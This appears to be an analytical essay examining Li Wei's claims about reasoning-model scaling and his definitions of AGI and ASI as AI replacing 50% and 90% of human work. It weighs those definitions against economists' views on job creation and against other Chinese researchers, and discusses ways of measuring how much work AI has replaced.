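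In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model also settled a famous problem by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, adds that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

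### Do the gains extend beyond mathematics?

Li's objection about generality is harder to settle. A single proof can't show how performance changes with test-time compute. To show that test-time compute was responsible for the proof, someone would have to give the same model different amounts of it and compare the results. The model, the computing power and the human guidance may all have changed between Claude's failed attempt and Alpöge's success.

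The argument Li imagined Altman and Amodei making doesn't depend on a curve, though. If one answer is worth more than the cost of a week's computing, a company can sensibly pay for it, even if nearly all other questions take seconds. Li's objection is good against a general scaling law but weak against that narrower claim.

Mathematics also has the advantage that Lean can check a proof automatically, just as DeepSeek's program could check R1-Zero's answers. Most work has no comparable check. In Li's other example, engineers have to build and test an aerospace vehicle to find out whether the design works.

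In tests, earlier reasoning models gained more on some tasks than on others. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the benefit of reasoning as the extra training compute needed to get the same improvement without it. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this benefit was four times as large on AIME-style math problems as on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI expects that some tasks gained almost nothing. In OpenAI's comparison of an early version of o1 with the non-reasoning model GPT-4o, people strongly preferred o1 for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

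Li thought that reasoning helped with writing. In the interview, he said that R1 could write classical Chinese poetry and imitate the novelist Lu Xun, which earlier models did badly, and he credited DeepSeek with extending chain-of-thought reasoning from science to literature. But he also supposed that DeepSeek had better Chinese data than its competitors, and DeepSeek trained R1 partly on writing examples from V3. The better poems are therefore weak evidence that reasoning itself improved the writing.

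## How does he define AGI, and how close does he think it is?

Li would say that AGI has arrived when AI can replace 50% of human work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) when it replaces 90%. He gives no year for either. In mid-February 2025 he doubted existing methods were enough to get there. By early March he hoped they would at least keep bringing AGI closer.

### Two tests based on work

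Li proposes the tests near the end of the InfoQ interview, when asked what AI programming will ultimately look like. He says AI's ultimate goal is to replace people in both intellectual and physical labor, and he sets two milestones along the way. At 50% replacement, half of society could live "a decent, free life" on social programs, perhaps a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, working or not). At 90%, society would be a technological utopia, or "communism" in some sense.

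He calls these his "verifiable definitions" of AGI and ASI. People more often define AGI by a model's capabilities, which makes it hard to settle whether a model qualifies. In September 2026, for example, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the company's new model Astra could be powerful enough. OpenAI released Astra the same day, so nobody could yet know how much work it would replace. The share of work a model replaces looks easier to check, since governments already count jobs and hours.

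But Li may also be thinking partly of capability. In the transcript, AGI arrives when AI "can replace" half of human work, and ASI when it "replaces" 90%. A model that nobody uses could meet the first definition but not the second. The difference in wording may be an accident of editing, but it matters because AI could be able to do a job for years before employers use it for that job.

Even actual replacement can take very different forms. In a town of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, for example, AI could take over half of the total hours in different ways. If it takes over half of each person's hours, all 100 can keep their jobs and work 20 hours a week. If it takes over all the work of 50 people, those 50 have no jobs and the other 50 work as much as before. Both cases count as 50% replacement, but Li's picture of half of society living on a basic income fits only the second.

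The share of work AI has replaced also depends on whether work is measured by hours or pay. If the 50 people who lost their jobs had earned 30% of the town's wages, AI would have replaced half of the work by hours but only 30% by pay. Li doesn't say which measure he would use.

The score also depends on whether new work counts. Suppose people in the town take on 1,000 hours of new work a week. AI still does 2,000 hours, but now out of 5,000, so its score drops to 40%. Suppose AI also starts writing a personal guidebook for every visitor, which nobody had ever paid a person to do and which would take people 4,000 hours a week. AI then does 6,000 hours out of 9,000, or 67%. If only the town's original work counts, the score is still 50%.

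Li's phrase "human work" suggests leaving out the guidebooks, but it leaves unclear how to count the new jobs. Counting only old jobs gives odd results over long periods. Most people in 1800 worked on farms, and machines now do most of that work. By that measure, machines passed 50% long ago, but half of humanity did not end up without work.

### Will new jobs last?

Li disagrees with the view, often based on that history, that AI will create as many jobs as it destroys. "It just does not make sense," he says in the interview, because superintelligence would soon replace the human labor in any new jobs too.

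Economists who study automation commonly reply that the amount of work isn't fixed. When machines make something cheaper, people can spend the savings on other things, and new tasks appear that people do better than machines, at least at first. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the loss of old tasks the displacement effect and the creation of new ones the reinstatement effect. Whether people end up with less to do depends on which effect is faster.

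Li's point that AI will take over the new jobs too does not settle this. Suppose that every year brings the town new tasks that take people 200 hours a week, while AI takes over a fixed share of whatever work people are doing. The amount of human work settles where gains and losses balance, which is at 200 divided by that share:

| Share of human work AI takes over each year | Average time a new task stays with people | Human work in the long run |
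|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 4,000 hours a week |
| 10% | 10 years | 2,000 hours a week |
| 50% | 2 years | 400 hours a week |

In every row, AI eventually takes over each new task, as Li predicts, but in the first row people still have as much work as they started with. Human work falls by 90% only if AI takes over new tasks about two years after they appear, and it disappears only if AI takes them over immediately. Li's conclusion therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over new tasks, which he describes only as "soon".

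There is reason to expect AI to take over work faster than earlier machines did. A power loom could not learn bookkeeping, so a weaver who lost work to it could look for a job that no machine could do. An AI system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would leave displaced workers no such jobs to move to. This may be what Li means when he says that new jobs also consist of human labor.

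However, his argument relies on superintelligence taking over the new jobs, and he defines superintelligence as AI that replaces 90% of human work. That comes close to assuming his conclusion. It also means the economists could be right for the whole period between his two milestones, and Li allows that new jobs may appear for a while.

Ability alone may not be enough, either. Some customers will want a human nurse or musician, and some laws require a person to sign off on a decision. Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar at Tsinghua University, said at a panel in Beijing in March 2024 that the speed of job losses would depend on how quickly AI improved and on changes in social systems, which strongly protect traditional industries. Bit Wise (2024) translated his remarks for the newsletter ChinaTalk in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*

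### Whose forecasts are they?

Both forecasts in the interview of how soon this might happen are other people's. Li says that Ilya Sutskever believes AGI is imminent and ASI not far away, and so worries most about making superintelligence safe. He also says that Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects "revolutionary changes in societal productivity" within three to five years. Counting from February 2025, that is 2028 to 2030.

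Li takes both men to be talking about AI replacing human labor on a large scale. Their forecasts may not be predictions about his own milestones, though his reading makes them sound that way. AI could raise productivity a great deal by helping people produce more, without replacing half of their work. Li presents the two as optimists, in contrast to unnamed skeptics, and doesn't put himself in either camp.

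His own statements about AGI concern whether current methods can reach it. He ends the essay of 14 February by asking whether the scaling laws for pre-training and reasoning models are enough by themselves, and whether ASI is "truly feasible". He answers that the path "likely requires more innovative breakthroughs", and that researchers may have to discover entirely new growth curves. Just before this, he argues that reasoning models might soon run into practical limits because users won't wait long for an answer.

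Li sounds far more certain in the interview, where he says new jobs are "destined" to fall to a superintelligence. In the essay, he questions whether such a superintelligence is feasible. Someone could consistently believe that superintelligence will come eventually and that today's methods won't produce it. But someone who read only the interview would overestimate Li's confidence.

Li was more hopeful at the end of his 3 March post. Trying deep research had removed his main objection to reasoning models. He now imagined models completing research projects that people could not, and he hoped further scaling would help the field move towards AGI "and eventually" ASI.

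Li gives no timetable for this hope, and he writes that it is unclear how far reinforcement learning can go. He opens the post by likening the three stages of scaling to the Chinese fable of an old man who starts digging away two mountains and trusts his descendants to finish the job. The comparison suggests persistence more than speed. In the post, he neither repeats nor retracts his view that AGI will need new breakthroughs.

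No dated statements by Li about AGI are known from 2023, 2024 or after 3 March 2025, so it is unclear how long he had held his February doubts or whether his optimism lasted.

### Other Chinese researchers

Li's February essay, prompted by an article by Zhang Junlin, was more cautious than Zhang Hongjiang had been a year earlier. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, said at the Beijing panel that people who expected scaling to reach its limits soon were "not real practitioners", and that anyone doing the work would believe in the scaling law. He conceded that there might not be enough data, but thought developers had many ways to make up for it.

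Li is a counterexample, because he had doubts even though he had run engineering for a team that built large models. He was also writing after OpenAI and DeepSeek had released their reasoning models, so his doubts could also cover a new kind of scaling.

Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, took a position on the panel closer to Li Wei's. In Bit Wise's translation, Li Hang says scaling has not reached its limits and large models are an important way to AGI, but they may never reproduce some aspects of human intelligence. He suggested combining language with images and other kinds of data to bring models closer to understanding the world, whereas Li Wei calls for breakthroughs in his essay but doesn't propose any.

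Doubts like these were common among senior Chinese scientists. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes "a chorus of ranking Chinese scientists" who thought it unwise to pursue AGI through large generative models alone. The report documents such criticism in government planning, research and public statements. These scientists objected to relying on a single approach, while Li was asking how far that approach could go. By March he was closer to Zhang Hongjiang's confidence than to their criticism.

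Li Wei went further than the panelists on jobs. Zhang Hongjiang expected AI to replace workers of average skill and a large share of assistants, such as legal assistants and analysts, and then manual workers as robots improved. But Zhang thought the most skilled people had nothing to worry about, and Li Hang expected the best and most creative to become more important. Li Wei's ultimate goal, in which AI replaces people "comprehensively", would leave no room for such a minority, although his 90% milestone would.

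### Measuring how much work AI has replaced

In February 2025 Li thought that useful applications were lagging behind the excitement about AI. In the interview, he says the leading apps of the smartphone era, such as Meituan for food delivery, Didi for taxis, and TikTok, had changed daily life, while large models were interesting to play with but "at best" on the verge of an explosion in applications. He also credits DeepSeek's R1 with hundreds of millions of users in a week, so he evidently didn't think that having many users proved a product's practical value.

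A count of users also would not show how close AI is to passing his 50% test. A business counts as a user whether AI runs its whole customer service department or drafts one email a week. If a quarter of all employees used AI every day, and each handed over one hour of an eight-hour day, AI would be doing only about 3% of all employees' hours. Even that might not reduce human work, because people could use the saved time to do more.

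Success rates on single tasks can be just as misleading. Suppose a company's AI agents complete, without help, half of the research tasks that staff give them. This doesn't mean the agents do half of the researchers' work, because the figure covers only tasks that staff chose to hand over and leaves out the time they spend deciding what to try, checking the results and redoing what failed. Agents would also succeed much less often on long projects. If a project needed four such tasks in a row and failures were independent, agents would complete it unaided only about 6% of the time.

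A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) makes a similar point about scientific discovery, which it compares to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a small rubber seal failed in the cold, although the engines and software worked. If AI does nine-tenths of a job but cannot be trusted with the rest, the employer still needs a person, who may then complete more jobs. To apply Li's test, researchers would have to survey people about how many hours of work they no longer do because AI does it, and what they do with that time.
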